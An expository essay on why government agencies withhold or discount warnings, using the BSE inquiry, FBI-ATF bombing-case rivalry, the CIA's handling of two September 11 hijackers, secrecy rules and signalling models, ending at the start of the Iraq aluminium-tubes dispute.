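Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. People who ate infected beef could catch a human form, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), which has killed 178 people in Britain. In January 1998 the government set up the BSE Inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, to establish how the disease emerged and how officials responded. It reported in October 2000.

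Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) first came to the notice of the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food in November 1986, when pathologists at its Central Veterinary Laboratory recognised it as a new disease of cattle. By December Raymond Bradley, the head of the pathology department, had written that if it was a cattle version of scrapie, a brain disease of sheep, it would have severe repercussions for exports and possibly for people.

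For the first half of 1987 the ministry's veterinary service kept information about the disease from becoming public. Phillips found that this embargo should not have happened and had made it harder to learn how far the disease had spread. Officials told agriculture ministers about the disease in June. By the end of the year officials were worried that farmers were sending visibly sick cattle to slaughter for food, and in February 1988 they proposed destroying such animals and compensating their owners. John MacGregor, the agriculture minister, hesitated. The ministry did not ask the government's chief medical officer, at the Department of Health, for advice until early March, about 16 months after the laboratory had identified the disease.

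The health department moved fairly quickly once it knew. The chief medical officer set up an expert group, which met in June and advised the government to destroy the sick cattle. Compulsory slaughter began in August 1988. According to The Independent, Phillips concluded that the measure "could and should have been introduced months earlier" if the two departments had collaborated promptly.

Blame avoidance explains part of this delay. The officials who kept the disease quiet in 1987 feared losing beef exports and causing a public scare. A false alarm would have done both at once, and the ministry would plainly have been responsible. If silence proved to be a mistake, the blame might not come for a decade, because brain diseases of this kind take years to appear in people. In the calculation above, F was therefore near and certain, while M was distant and doubtful. This explanation is an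 inference. Phillips did not find that officials had withheld information from the health department to protect their careers, and he thought that most of those who dealt with BSE came out of it with credit.

Phillips gave more weight to what officials sincerely believed. People had eaten sheep with scrapie for about two centuries without apparent harm, so officials thought the risk from cattle was remote and treated BSE as an animal health problem. Here too, the agency's mission shaped its judgment. Phillips also found that the government had not lied. It kept reassuring the public because it was so anxious to prevent an overreaction, which he judged a mistake.

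According to The Independent, the Department of Health worried about a public scare in 1989, and the agriculture ministry decided without it to ban the use of cattle brains and certain other organs in human food. The later history is therefore more complicated than an agriculture ministry hiding a danger from a health department. The ban probably protected more people than the slaughter scheme, which removed only visibly ill animals. Contact between the two departments was still inadequate in February 1996, a month before the health secretary announced that BSE was the likely cause of ten cases of vCJD.

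### Competing for the credit in bombing cases

Usually only one agency can take charge of a case, so an agency that passes on a promising lead may be giving its rival the arrest, the press conference and an argument for a larger budget. In the United States, the FBI and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) are well placed to compete in this way because both belong to the Justice Department and federal law lets both investigate most bombings.

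The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Explosives Investigation Coordination Between the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Bureau* (2009) is an audit of how the FBI and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives worked together. The auditors interviewed more than 100 employees, visited eight places where both agencies had offices, and surveyed managers, explosives specialists and local bomb squads.

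They found that field offices tended to send people to the larger and more sensational incidents, and that FBI and ATF agents sometimes raced each other to the scene. Some squad managers admitted to working on the principle that the agency that arrived first would lead the case. After a bombing in Times Square in March 2008, ATF tried to have a suspect charged while the FBI was already investigating him. A federal prosecutor had to decide between the agencies and chose the FBI.

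FBI and ATF agents seldom handed bombing cases over to each other. According to ATF's records for 2003 to 2008, the FBI transferred about 26 cases a year to ATF, which had about 830 bombing cases a year. ATF transferred about seven a year to the FBI, which had some 590. The FBI's system could not count its transfers. Some local bomb squads added to the problem by reporting incidents to only one of the agencies.

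From 2004 the attorney general required the FBI and ATF to report explosives incidents to a single database run by ATF. The FBI supplied its old records that year and then stopped. Between 2004 and 2008 its staff instead entered 4,454 incidents in an internal FBI database. Managers said they used these entries only to allocate resources and evaluate personnel. The specialists' work therefore counted towards the FBI's staffing and their own appraisals, but other investigators could not find it in the shared database.

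Investigators need many records of past bombings to notice that similar devices are turning up in several cities, so whoever withheld records was withholding part of a possible warning, even though a single record is not a warning by itself. The auditors concluded that separate databases kept the agencies from determining trends accurately.

Rivalry over credit would explain much of this, but the auditors instead blamed unclear rules about which agency was in charge, and an agency may race to a scene to defend its authority without caring who gets the praise. The best evidence that rivalry is not the whole explanation is that ATF neglected its own database, reporting only 248 of the 819 explosives cases its agents opened from March to June 2008. More than half of the local bomb squads in the survey also rarely or never used the database, although they were not competing with ATF for federal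 cases. Most people gained nothing by reporting to it. When the auditors asked why it went unused, 41 per cent of those who gave reasons said that it was difficult to use and 27 per cent that it demanded too much detail and time.

Headquarters officials played down the quarrel, telling the auditors that significant conflicts no longer occurred and that recent disputes came from personality clashes. But the auditors heard of disputes in six of the eight places they visited. Among the specialists who answered the survey, 33 per cent at ATF and 40 per cent at the FBI had taken part in at least one dispute during the previous two years. Managers were more positive. About 31 per cent said that the agencies worked very well together, and another 51 per cent reported only isolated problems. About a third of those who received the survey did not reply, and people with a grievance may have been more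 likely to answer.

The FBI and ATF cooperated well after a bomb damaged the federal courthouse in San Diego in May 2008. Because the target was a federal building, the FBI had an undisputed claim to lead the investigation, and ATF supported it. With the lead settled, neither agency could gain by holding anything back.

The two agencies agreed, in a joint reply that ATF published, that they needed to share information better. The Department of Justice later told Congress that it had carried out some of the recommendations. But the Washington Times (2011) reported that in February of that year, more than a year after the audit, the acting inspector general, Cynthia Schnedar, was still citing the two agencies' failure to coordinate on explosives as an example of poor counterterrorism work.

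### How well blame avoidance predicts conduct

Hood and colleagues tested the theory on two failures in British school examinations. In August 2000 the Scottish Qualifications Authority, the public body that ran Scotland's exams, gave 16,748 of about 147,000 candidates incomplete results or none at all. In England in 2002, officials had to regrade papers after complaints that the exam boards had moved the grade boundaries, and 1,945 candidates received better grades.

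The Scottish case began with a warning that was late and too mild. On 28 June the authority's chief executive said it was on course to deliver the results on 10 August. At the beginning of August, the authority told the Scottish government that about 5,000 results were missing, affecting some 4,000 candidates, roughly a quarter of the number eventually affected. The chief executive may have been protecting the authority, but he may not have known how bad things were, since staff took weeks to count the errors.

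Hood and colleagues expected officeholders to retreat in stages, first denying the problem, then admitting the problem but not responsibility for it, and accepting responsibility only when they had no alternative. They collected 431 newspaper articles on the Scottish failure and 231 on the English one, covering about 100 days for each. They scored the blame in each day's articles and classified how ministers and exam bodies responded.

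The prediction fitted the ministers' behaviour only loosely. As predicted, they admitted personal responsibility only after trying other responses, 14 days after the hostile coverage began in Scotland and 18 days after it began in England. But in both countries they announced inquiries before denying anything. The prediction fitted the exam bodies less well. The Scottish authority apologised from the start and its chief executive resigned on the third day, while the English regulator mostly denied that there was a problem and never accepted responsibility. Hood and colleagues suggest that people's personalities may explain some of these differences better than their positions.

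They also tried to measure whether the responses worked. In Scotland, none of the eleven ministerial responses they tested had a detectable effect on the next day's blame. In England, seven of twelve did. Two of those were quick rebuttals and were followed by more blame. The other five were followed by less, and four of them involved accepting responsibility and offering an apology or a remedy.

Delegation did little to protect ministers from blame. England had more separate bodies between the minister and the exams than Scotland did, so its minister had more people to blame, and she sacked the head of the regulator. She still resigned, on day 71, while no Scottish minister did. Two cases can't settle the matter, and both concern blame after a public failure, when a warning could no longer help. But they suggest that officials who pass an awkward warning to a committee may get less protection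 than they hope for. They may still do so, because they decide based on the protection they expect.

Hood argues, in Boerbaitz's summary, that blame can do good as well as harm, because accusations and counter-accusations can teach the public how the organisations involved work, and a reorganisation meant to deflect blame sometimes also improves the agency. A quarrel over a missed warning can inform the public in the same way, since each side has a reason to produce the memo that shows what it told the other and when. Fear of blame also makes some officials speak up. If M fell to zero in the calculation above, an official who cared only about blame would withhold every warning that had any chance of being false.

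## How classification stops a warning

An intelligence official who wants to avoid blame can easily find a rule that lets her keep a warning to herself, because classification rules already forbid her to share most of what she knows. The same rules can also stop an official who wants to pass the warning on.

### What the rules protect

Governments often classify information to protect the way they got it. The text of an intercepted phone call may be harmless, but the callers will change phones if they learn that someone is listening. A human source who is exposed can be killed. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow until the FBI arrested him in 1994, betrayed at least ten people whom the Soviet authorities then executed.

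The United States classifies information at three levels, based on the harm that disclosure could do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Officials need a clearance for the relevant level, which they get only after a background check. These levels stop a warning at the second step of its path, when the holder looks for someone to tell. Many of the people who could act, such as city police officers, airport managers and hospital doctors, have no clearance, and getting one can take months.

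Under the need-to-know rule, a person with a clearance can see a secret only if whoever holds it decides that the person's duties require it. This limits how much any one traitor or careless employee can give away, but the holder often can't tell who needs the secret. A CIA officer with a photograph of an unknown man may not know that an FBI agent has spent months looking for him, and the agent can't ask for a photograph he has never heard of. The rule can therefore stop a warning at the first step, by separating two people who would have recognised the danger together.

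Agencies keep information from their most fragile sources in compartments. Each compartment has its own list of approved people, and even someone with a Top Secret clearance cannot get in without being on the list. Compartments stop warnings as need-to-know does, but more firmly, because an official may not even know that a compartment exists.

Originator control forbids a recipient to pass information on without the consent of the agency that produced it. That agency knows best which details would expose its source, and it may share more readily if it trusts the recipient not to pass them on. But the rule can block a warning that the recipient needs to send to a third agency. If FBI officials see that a CIA report matters to the airlines' regulator, they have to ask the CIA for permission to share it, and the CIA may refuse, take a week to reply or forget to reply.

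### The wall

The separation of intelligence work from criminal investigation, known in the United States as "the wall", protects the rights of suspects and the evidence that prosecutors bring to court. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 lets a special court approve wiretaps, and later also searches, on evidence that the target is working for a foreign power. An ordinary warrant requires evidence of a crime. To keep detectives from using intelligence surveillance to avoid that requirement, judges allowed the results in criminal trials only if the surveillance had been done primarily to gather intelligence.

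In 1995 the attorney general, Janet Reno, issued procedures for contacts between FBI intelligence investigators and prosecutors. They required the FBI to tell the Justice Department's Criminal Division when the facts reasonably indicated a significant federal crime. But contact fell sharply, because agents believed they could lose a wiretap by talking to prosecutors. The FBI's deputy director told them that contacting prosecutors without permission was a "career stopper". An internal Justice Department review in 1999 found that staff largely misunderstood the procedures and often misapplied them. By then the FBI had also put a wall between its own intelligence agents and its own criminal agents.

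In 2000 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court learned of errors in about 100 applications for surveillance, many of which misdescribed how well the FBI kept intelligence and criminal investigators apart. The court then required anyone at the FBI who read the resulting intelligence to sign a certificate acknowledging that only the court could approve sharing it with criminal investigators. A former FBI unit chief recalled that staff called the certificate "a contempt letter" and feared for their jobs.

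The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, also had to mark any report that drew on this kind of surveillance. Checking each report would have caused delays, so the NSA put the same label on all its counterterrorism reports to the FBI, including those that did not draw on that surveillance. Nobody could pass the contents of a labeled report to criminal investigators without permission unless there was a direct threat to life.

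### Mihdhar and Hazmi

The CIA became aware of two of the September 11 hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, about twenty months before the attacks. The bipartisan 9/11 Commission and the Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* traced what happened to the information.

In late 1999 the NSA learned that several members of an al-Qaeda "operational cadre" planned to travel to Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia. It knew them only as Khalid, Nawaf and Salem, and shared this information with both the CIA and the FBI. The CIA identified the first man as Khalid al-Mihdhar. In early January 2000 it obtained a copy of his passport as he passed through Dubai and found that he had a visa for several visits to the United States. His visa application gave New York as his destination.

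An FBI agent on loan to the CIA unit that tracked Osama bin Laden saw the cables and within hours drafted a report to the FBI that included the visa. He could not send it without a CIA supervisor's approval. That afternoon a CIA desk officer, on the instructions of the unit's deputy chief, added a note to the draft asking him to hold off for now. About three hours later the same desk officer wrote in an internal cable that the FBI had received Mihdhar's travel documents. Investigators found nothing to confirm this. About a week later the agent asked the deputy chief whether the report was "a no go" or needed rewriting. Investigators found no reply, and everyone involved said they could not remember the report.

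Meanwhile a CIA officer on loan to FBI headquarters told two FBI supervisors about the gathering in Malaysia. He then e-mailed his CIA colleagues a detailed account of what he had told the supervisors, in case the FBI later complained that it had not heard everything. His account did not mention the visa.

Mihdhar, Hazmi and a third man flew from Malaysia to Bangkok on 8 January, and the CIA lost them. In March it learned from a cable that Hazmi had flown on to Los Angeles on 15 January, but not that Mihdhar had been on the same flight. Several people in the bin Laden unit opened the cable, but the desk officer who had followed the case had moved on to other work. Nobody told the FBI or put either man on the State Department's watch list. According to Zegart, George Tenet, the CIA's director, later admitted that the agency should have done both as soon as it knew about Mihdhar's visa.

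Hazmi and Mihdhar settled in San Diego under their real names. They rented rooms from an FBI informant, and Hazmi appeared in the telephone directory. Mihdhar left the country in June 2000.

In October 2000 al-Qaeda bombed the American warship *Cole* in Yemen, killing 17 sailors. FBI investigators were soon looking for a man known as Khallad, who had helped direct the attack. In January 2001 an informant who worked with both the CIA and the FBI said he was 90 per cent sure that a photograph from the Kuala Lumpur gathering showed Khallad. The man in the photograph was actually Hazmi, but Khallad had been at the gathering too. The identification linked Mihdhar to an active FBI murder case. An FBI agent attended most of the meeting with the informant, who spoke almost no English, but the CIA officer usually didn't translate for him. The CIA recorded the identification only in its internal operational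 cables, which the FBI agent had no access to. The Commission took this as a lapse between colleagues who got on well.

On 11 June 2001 an FBI headquarters analyst and a CIA analyst, whom the Commission calls "Jane" and "Dave", met the New York agents investigating the *Cole* bombing. Jane showed the agents three photographs from Kuala Lumpur and asked if they recognised another suspect. They wanted to know who had taken the pictures and why. Jane had found the NSA's reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East, but she held them back because of the NSA's label. The New York agents would have recognised the facility from their work on al-Qaeda's 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa. Dave knew about the visa, Hazmi's flight and the identification of Khallad. He volunteered nothing, and later told investigators that he was not authorised to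 answer the FBI's questions about CIA information.

Mihdhar received a new visa two days after that meeting and flew to New York on 4 July. On 21 August an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, reviewing the old cables in her spare time, found the one about Hazmi's flight. The next day immigration officials confirmed that Mihdhar had come back. On 24 August the State Department put both men on its watch list.

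Jane telephoned the New York office to say that a request was coming, but did not send a draft until 28 August. She marked it "routine", which gave the office 30 days. A criminal agent on the *Cole* case wanted to join the search. Jane told him that the wall prevented this and asked him to delete his copy of the request. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die". The FBI gave the search to a single intelligence agent who had never handled such a case. He began on 4 September, searching records and checking hotels in New York. He also drafted a request to the Los Angeles office, which went out on 11 September. That morning Mihdhar and Hazmi helped hijack the airliner that crashed into the Pentagon.

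The Commission thought the FBI might have found the two men if it had put more people on the search, though it would have needed luck as well as skill. The FBI could then have held them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case.

### What the rules forbade and what officials thought they forbade

| Date | What kept the information from investigators | What the rules allowed |
|---|---|---|
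| January 2000 | The CIA put the report about the visa on hold | The FBI agent at the CIA needed approval to send it, which a CIA supervisor could have given |
| March 2000 | Nobody reported Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles | The CIA could have told the FBI |
| January 2001 | The CIA recorded the identification of Khallad only in cables closed to the FBI agent | The CIA could have sent the FBI a separate report |
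| June 2001 | Jane held back the NSA's reports, and Dave said nothing | Jane could have asked the NSA for permission, and Dave could have asked his managers |
| August 2001 | FBI headquarters kept criminal agents out of the search | They could have searched under the existing *Cole* case |

Secrecy rules did bar the FBI agent at the CIA from telling his own bureau about the visa, even by telephone, and Jane from reading the NSA's reports aloud to the New York agents. But both needed only a supervisor's or another agency's consent. The NSA usually answered such requests within one to five business days. Jane asked on 27 August, eleven weeks after the New York meeting, and the NSA agreed by the next day. The NSA had also sent its original reports to the FBI's New York office about eighteen months earlier, so that office already had some of the information she withheld.

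In August the mistake was about the law. The Commission concluded that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules, since Mihdhar was wanted for his possible connection to the *Cole* bombing and the criminal agents already had a case open on the bombing. Jane had consulted an FBI lawyer who, by her account, agreed with her reading of the rules, although the lawyer could not remember what she had advised.

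Nobody looked for a way around the restriction either. A New York agent later agreed that the criminal agents could have left the room in June while an intelligence agent heard the answers, but said that this hadn't occurred to him at the time. Officials facing an unclear rule and a severe penalty tend to do much less than the rule allows. In the previous section's calculation of blame, the rules had raised F, the penalty for passing on a warning that proves false, because officials now risked punishment for passing on any warning, even a true one.

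Secrecy was only part of the problem. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General also blamed the FBI's weak analysis and its poor arrangements for distributing intelligence. The bureau recorded what it learned about the meeting in Malaysia in a briefing document and an e-mail, not in any file that agents could search. The 30-day deadline came from the FBI's own judgment of the case, and the bureau's culture, as described above, valued arrests over intelligence.

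### Secrets as property

The early twentieth-century German sociologist Max Weber argued that officials' power rests on knowing things that parliaments and rivals do not, so they keep more secret than their work requires. If he was right, some secrets protect the agency that holds them, and revealing them would not endanger any foreign source.

In *Secrecy* (1998), Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a US senator who chaired a commission on government secrecy in the 1990s, described a kind of market in which agencies hoard secrets as assets and share them only in exchange for other agencies' secrets. A secret is valuable because few people have it, so it loses some of its value each time its owner shares it. On this account, information goes to agencies that have something to trade, which may not be the ones that need it. A health department or a city police force with no secrets of its own would get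 very little.

Moynihan's most striking example was Venona, the US Army's project to decode Soviet intelligence messages from the 1940s, which exposed Soviet spies in the American government. He argued from a 1949 FBI memo that General Omar Bradley had decided not to tell President Truman about it. Other historians think Truman learned much of the substance anyway, because the FBI was warning the White House about some of the same people without saying how it knew.

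There was ill feeling between the FBI and the CIA before September 2001. An FBI supervisor on loan to the CIA's bin Laden unit said he had "walked into a buzz saw", and CIA staff described another FBI agent there as a "mole" for his New York office. One CIA employee told investigators the agency was not going to "spoon feed" the FBI. These attitudes make it more plausible that someone held back the visa report to keep the case for the CIA.

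Some evidence weighs against hoarding as the explanation. From July 1999 to 10 September 2001, the same unit sent out more than 1,000 formal reports, most of them to the FBI. The deputy chief named in the note that put the visa report on hold asked CIA managers in July 2001 whether they could send the FBI the identification of Khallad, though they did not do so until 30 August. Hoarding also can't easily explain the wall inside the FBI, because the agents on both sides worked for the same bureau. Moynihan's argument is persuasive as a general account of how agencies treat secrets, but investigators never established why the CIA held back the visa report, so the evidence does not show that rivalry was the reason.

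### The risk of telling more people

Besides protecting sources, secrecy limits the number of people who could leak. Suppose each person who can see a secret has a one in 100,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, and that they act independently. The chance of a leak that year is about one in 10,000 if ten people can see the secret, 1 per cent if 1,000 can, and 63 per cent if 100,000 can. These figures are invented, and leakers are not spread evenly across agencies, but a leak becomes likely when enough people have access, even if each of them is very trustworthy.

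After the September 11 attacks, the State Department put many of its diplomatic cables on a military network that hundreds of thousands of people could use. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of them and gave them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. In response, the State Department took its cables off the network. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, gave journalists documents about the agency's surveillance programmes. His work as a systems administrator had given him access to files he did not need for his duties.

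Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer systems for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, was arrested in 2023 for posting classified reports in an online chat group, many of them about the war in Ukraine. Air Force investigators found that some of his colleagues had noticed him seeking out intelligence he did not need. They did not tell security officials everything they knew, partly because they feared the officials would overreact.

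Manning and Teixeira could both take material produced by other agencies because those agencies had shared it. Their leaks are strong evidence against placing whole collections on widely used networks, but much weaker evidence against telling a dozen *Cole* investigators about one man's visa. On the figures above, telling twelve more people would have raised the yearly chance of a leak by about one in 8,000.

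The disclosures also had some public value. Snowden's led Congress to end the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which a federal appeals court ruled the law had never authorised. This is relevant to whether the government should have kept the programme secret from the public, but has little bearing on how widely agencies should share reports with one another.

### A conclusion without its source

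Agencies often get around these rules by removing the sensitive details. The CIA puts what it can share in a section of a cable called a "tear line". The recipient might read that a group is planning to attack a port, without learning whether the information came from an intercepted call, a paid informant or another government.

When classification hides the source of a warning, the recipient can't check the claim. The *Cole* investigators' questions about the photographs were ordinary ones for detectives, who can't judge how much a picture matters without knowing why someone took it. The recipient also can't tell whether two reports came from the same source. Suppose officials think there is a 5 per cent chance that an attack is being planned, and that a report of the plan is five times as likely if the plan exists as if it does not. One report raises their estimate to 21 per cent, and a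 second, independent report raises it to 57 per cent. If both came from the same informant, the estimate should stay at about 21 per cent, but only someone who knows the sources can tell which figure is right.

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials relied heavily on an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. German intelligence was handling him and did not let the CIA question him until 2004, when his story fell apart. Officials had given a badly sourced warning too much weight.

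A cleared official who believes a warning may still be unable to use it, because the people she has to persuade can't see the evidence. On 5 July 2001, officials from domestic agencies attended a briefing on the al-Qaeda threat. According to the 9/11 Commission, they were told they could not issue advisories based on it. An airport manager asked to pay for more guards would have had to accept that the danger was real without seeing the evidence.

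Leaving the conclusion out of a warning can do as much damage as leaving out the source. On 4 September 2001 FBI headquarters sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines, a message about Zacarias Moussaoui, the flight student in Minneapolis. The message gave the known facts but left out the case agent's opinion that Moussaoui planned to hijack an aircraft. It also included the FAA's comment that Middle Eastern students often attended American flight schools. The agent's supervisor sent him to the local FAA office to fill in what was missing, but the FAA seems to have taken no action.

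### Sharing rules since 2001

Congress lowered the wall in October 2001, weeks after the attacks. The Patriot Act let the government seek intelligence surveillance if gathering intelligence was "a significant purpose" of it, so the surveillance could have a criminal purpose too. In November 2002 the appeals court for intelligence surveillance upheld the change and held that the 1978 act had never required the government to keep prosecutors away from intelligence investigations.

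A 2004 law created a director of national intelligence to oversee the intelligence agencies. It also made permanent the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines their reports on terrorism. In January 2009 the director ordered agencies to make what they collect available to colleagues who need it for their mission, and to justify refusing any request. Until then, the official asking for information usually had to justify the request.

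Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, changed the default for originator control. Before then, an agency that received another's classified information generally needed permission to pass it to a third. For documents created after the order took effect, the receiving agency can pass them to other agencies whose staff meet the access rules, unless the originator has marked them in advance as needing its permission. Better rules for sharing do not ensure that anyone will connect the information, as the attempt to bomb an airliner that same month showed.

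In 2011, after Chelsea Manning's disclosures, President Obama ordered agencies to set up programmes to detect employees who might leak. In 2024 Congress barred the FBI from searching one large store of intercepted communications solely for evidence of a crime, with some exceptions, including threats to life. This restored a small part of the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations, but the new limit applies to searches rather than to the agents who work on a case.

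In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another and to review whether they were classifying too much. The order left need-to-know and originator control in place, and both rules still apply to warnings based on secret evidence, including the results of classified tests of AI models.

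## How an agency judges a warning from a rival

Classified warnings often omit their source, so the officials who read them have to judge them largely by which agency sent them. They have good reason to give a rival's warning less weight if the rival often raises false alarms or gains by exaggerating, but not if they merely dislike the rival or don't want to be seen following it.

### What an alarm is worth

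Bayes's rule is the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose a threat is real in 1 per cent of the cases an agency watches. The agency raises an alarm 80 per cent of the time when the threat is real and 10 per cent of the time when it is not. In 10,000 cases, 100 threats are real and the agency raises the alarm for 80 of them. It also raises 990 false alarms in the other 9,900 cases. Only 80 of its 1,070 alarms are true, so an official who hears one should put the chance of a real threat at about 7.5 per cent.

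If the official thinks the agency raises a false alarm 40 per cent of the time when nothing is wrong, he expects 3,960 false alarms alongside the same 80 true ones, and he should put the chance at about 2 per cent. His arithmetic is correct in both cases, and the estimates differ only because of his opinion of the sender. That opinion may decide whether he acts. If the harm would cost 40 times as much as a precaution that prevents it, the precaution is worth taking whenever the chance is above 2.5 per cent.

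An official who acts on the lower figure has judged the warning fairly if the agency really does raise false alarms that often. If its true rate is 10 per cent, he has discounted the warning, even if he calculated carefully. He could estimate the rate by keeping a record of the agency's false alarms. Over 20 quiet months, a source with the lower rate would raise two on average and a source with the higher rate would raise eight. If he treated five or more as a sign of an unreliable source, he would misjudge either kind only about one time in 20. But he needs to know how many months were quiet, and officials seldom record that a rival sent them nothing.

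An alarm about a rare threat is also evidence that the agency raising it is unreliable. Suppose the official thinks his rival is equally likely to be reliable or prone to false alarms. One alarm should raise his estimate of the threat's probability from 1 to about 3 per cent. It should also raise his estimate that the rival is prone to false alarms from 50 to 79 per cent, so he will give its next alarm less weight. This reasoning is sound, but it can mislead him badly if he never learns whether the first alarm was true.

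### A sender who wants a stronger response

An agency can have reason to doubt a rival's warning even when the rival knows the truth, because the sender often does not pay for the response. A health department that wants farmers to destroy sick cattle may not have to compensate them, so it may want more cattle destroyed than the agriculture ministry thinks necessary.

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), using a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it. They showed that the sender will, in effect, report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, but the theorem stands.

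In a simple version of the model, the sender faces no direct penalty for anything it says, and the receiver cannot check it. The severity of a danger is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The receiver wants a response equal to the severity, while the sender wants one larger by b, the sender's bias. Each loses the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wanted.

If b is 0.05, the sender can't simply report the exact severity. If the receiver believed every figure, a sender who saw 0.40 would report 0.45 and get the response it wanted. The receiver would expect this and subtract 0.05, the sender would add more, and soon the figures would mean nothing. Broad categories such as "minor" and "grave" can survive because a sender who exaggerates has to move up a whole category, which would usually produce a larger response than even the sender wants.

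The receiver responds to each category with its midpoint, and at the boundary between two neighboring categories the sender must be indifferent between the two responses. The sender's preferred response at the boundary must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints, which requires each category to be 4b wider than the one below it. With N categories, the extra widths add up to 2N(N − 1)b, which must be less than 1 to leave room for the lowest category.

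At a bias of 0.05, the extra widths take up 0.6 of the scale for three categories. With four they would take up 1.2, which is more than the whole scale, so at most three categories can exist. The three share the remaining 0.4 equally, which puts the boundaries at 0.133 and 0.467. The gravest category covers more than half the scale, so a sender who knows that a catastrophe is coming has no message that would distinguish it from a danger half as severe.

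| Sender's bias (b) | Most categories possible | Range of the gravest category | Cut in the receiver's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.737 to 1 | 96 per cent |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.467 to 1 | 81 per cent |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 to 1 | 63 per cent |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 to 1 | 27 per cent |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | none |

The last column compares a receiver who hears the message with one who hears nothing. A mildly biased sender is still very useful. At a bias of 0.25 or more, messages convey no information, and the receiver does best to ignore the sender even though the sender knows the truth.

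The table shows the best outcome the two agencies can reach, and they may do worse. If the receiver ignores everything the sender says, the sender has no reason to choose its words carefully, and the receiver is then right to ignore them. Two agencies with nearly the same aims can get stuck this way. The model also leaves out reputation, which matters to agencies that have to deal with each other for decades.

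Davis (2021), in *War as an Internal Information Problem*, applies the same reasoning to a leader and an intelligence agency that is keener on war than the leader is. The agency learns whether the country's forces are strong, middling or weak. It reports weakness honestly, because it does not want a war the country would lose, but it calls middling forces strong so that the leader will make harsher demands and war will become more likely. The leader can therefore believe a report of weakness, but should take a report of strength to mean only that the forces are not weak. Davis labelled the paper an extremely preliminary draft, and a model is not evidence of how real agencies behave. Still, it suggests that it is sensible to give more weight to a warning that goes against the sender's interest. For example, if air force officers say that bombing will not stop an enemy, their army colleagues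 have little reason to doubt them.

### Evidence the receiver can check

A biased sender is much less of a problem if it can prove what it says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this theory to two 1981 papers by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who assumed that a sender can withhold information but cannot lie.

Suppose a laboratory has measured how badly a food is contaminated, on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants the food regulator to respond as strongly as possible. It will hand over a reading of 0.9. A regulator who receives no reading can then infer that it was below 0.9 and might guess 0.45, so a laboratory with a reading of 0.8 also does better to hand it over. The same reasoning applies to 0.7 and on down the scale, until only a laboratory that found no contamination stays silent. The laboratory's bias makes its unsupported word less useful, but it also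 gives the laboratory a reason to disclose its reading.

This works only if the regulator knows that the laboratory took a reading and has staff who can interpret it. If secrecy rules might have kept the reading back, the regulator can't infer much from the laboratory's silence. When a rival hands over evidence that is easy to check, its motives hardly matter. The receiver may still reject the evidence after checking it, but has no good reason to give it less weight because of who sent it.

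### Ideas from rivals

People may nonetheless resist a rival's evidence because using it feels like losing. *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge* (Menon, Thompson and Choi, 2006) compared how people react to good ideas from rivals in their own organisation and from rivals at a competitor. According to a summary of the same title from Chicago Booth, the business school where Menon taught, the participants were MBA students. They wrote about their own rivalries, rated how they felt about the rival, and said how much time and money they would spend on learning from that person.

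The more an internal rival threatened the participants, the more they avoided that rival's knowledge. With external rivals, participants who felt more threatened wanted the knowledge more. In a second study, participants expected to lose more personal status by using an internal rival's idea than an external rival's, and so they valued it less. Using a colleague's idea can look like admitting that the colleague is better, whereas using a competitor's can look like vigilance.

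In the third study, some participants first wrote a few sentences about a quality they valued in themselves, an exercise psychologists call self-affirmation. They were then less defensive than the others about an internal rival's ideas and less eager for an outsider's. This is better evidence of a cause than the first study's correlation, because the researchers changed how people felt about themselves and then saw their judgments change. But the participants were MBA students judging business ideas. An official who ignores a warning risks more than embarrassment, and that might make her readier to listen.

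Another agency could be seen as either an external or an internal rival. Officials at the CIA and the FBI do not compete for the same promotions, and each agency has its own headquarters, training and traditions, so they resemble employees of different firms. On that view they should be eager for each other's knowledge. But agencies also serve one president and draw on one budget, and their analysts often write joint reports. An analyst can therefore be outdone by a counterpart who does the same job at another agency, in front of an audience they share. This probably makes the counterpart closer to an internal rival, although that is a guess from the theory and the studies did not test it.

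### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In a dispute between American agencies in 2001 and 2002, the CIA warned that Iraq was reviving its nuclear weapons programme and discounted a rival's evidence to the contrary, even though anyone could check that evidence. The warning was false. The main accounts are the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) and the *Case Study* of Iraq published in 2005 by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb.

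In early 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy, each 900 mm long and 81 mm across, with walls 3.3 mm thick. The United Nations barred Iraq from importing them because they could have nuclear uses. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed inside a tube called a rotor, which has to be strong. On 10 April the CIA reported that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program".

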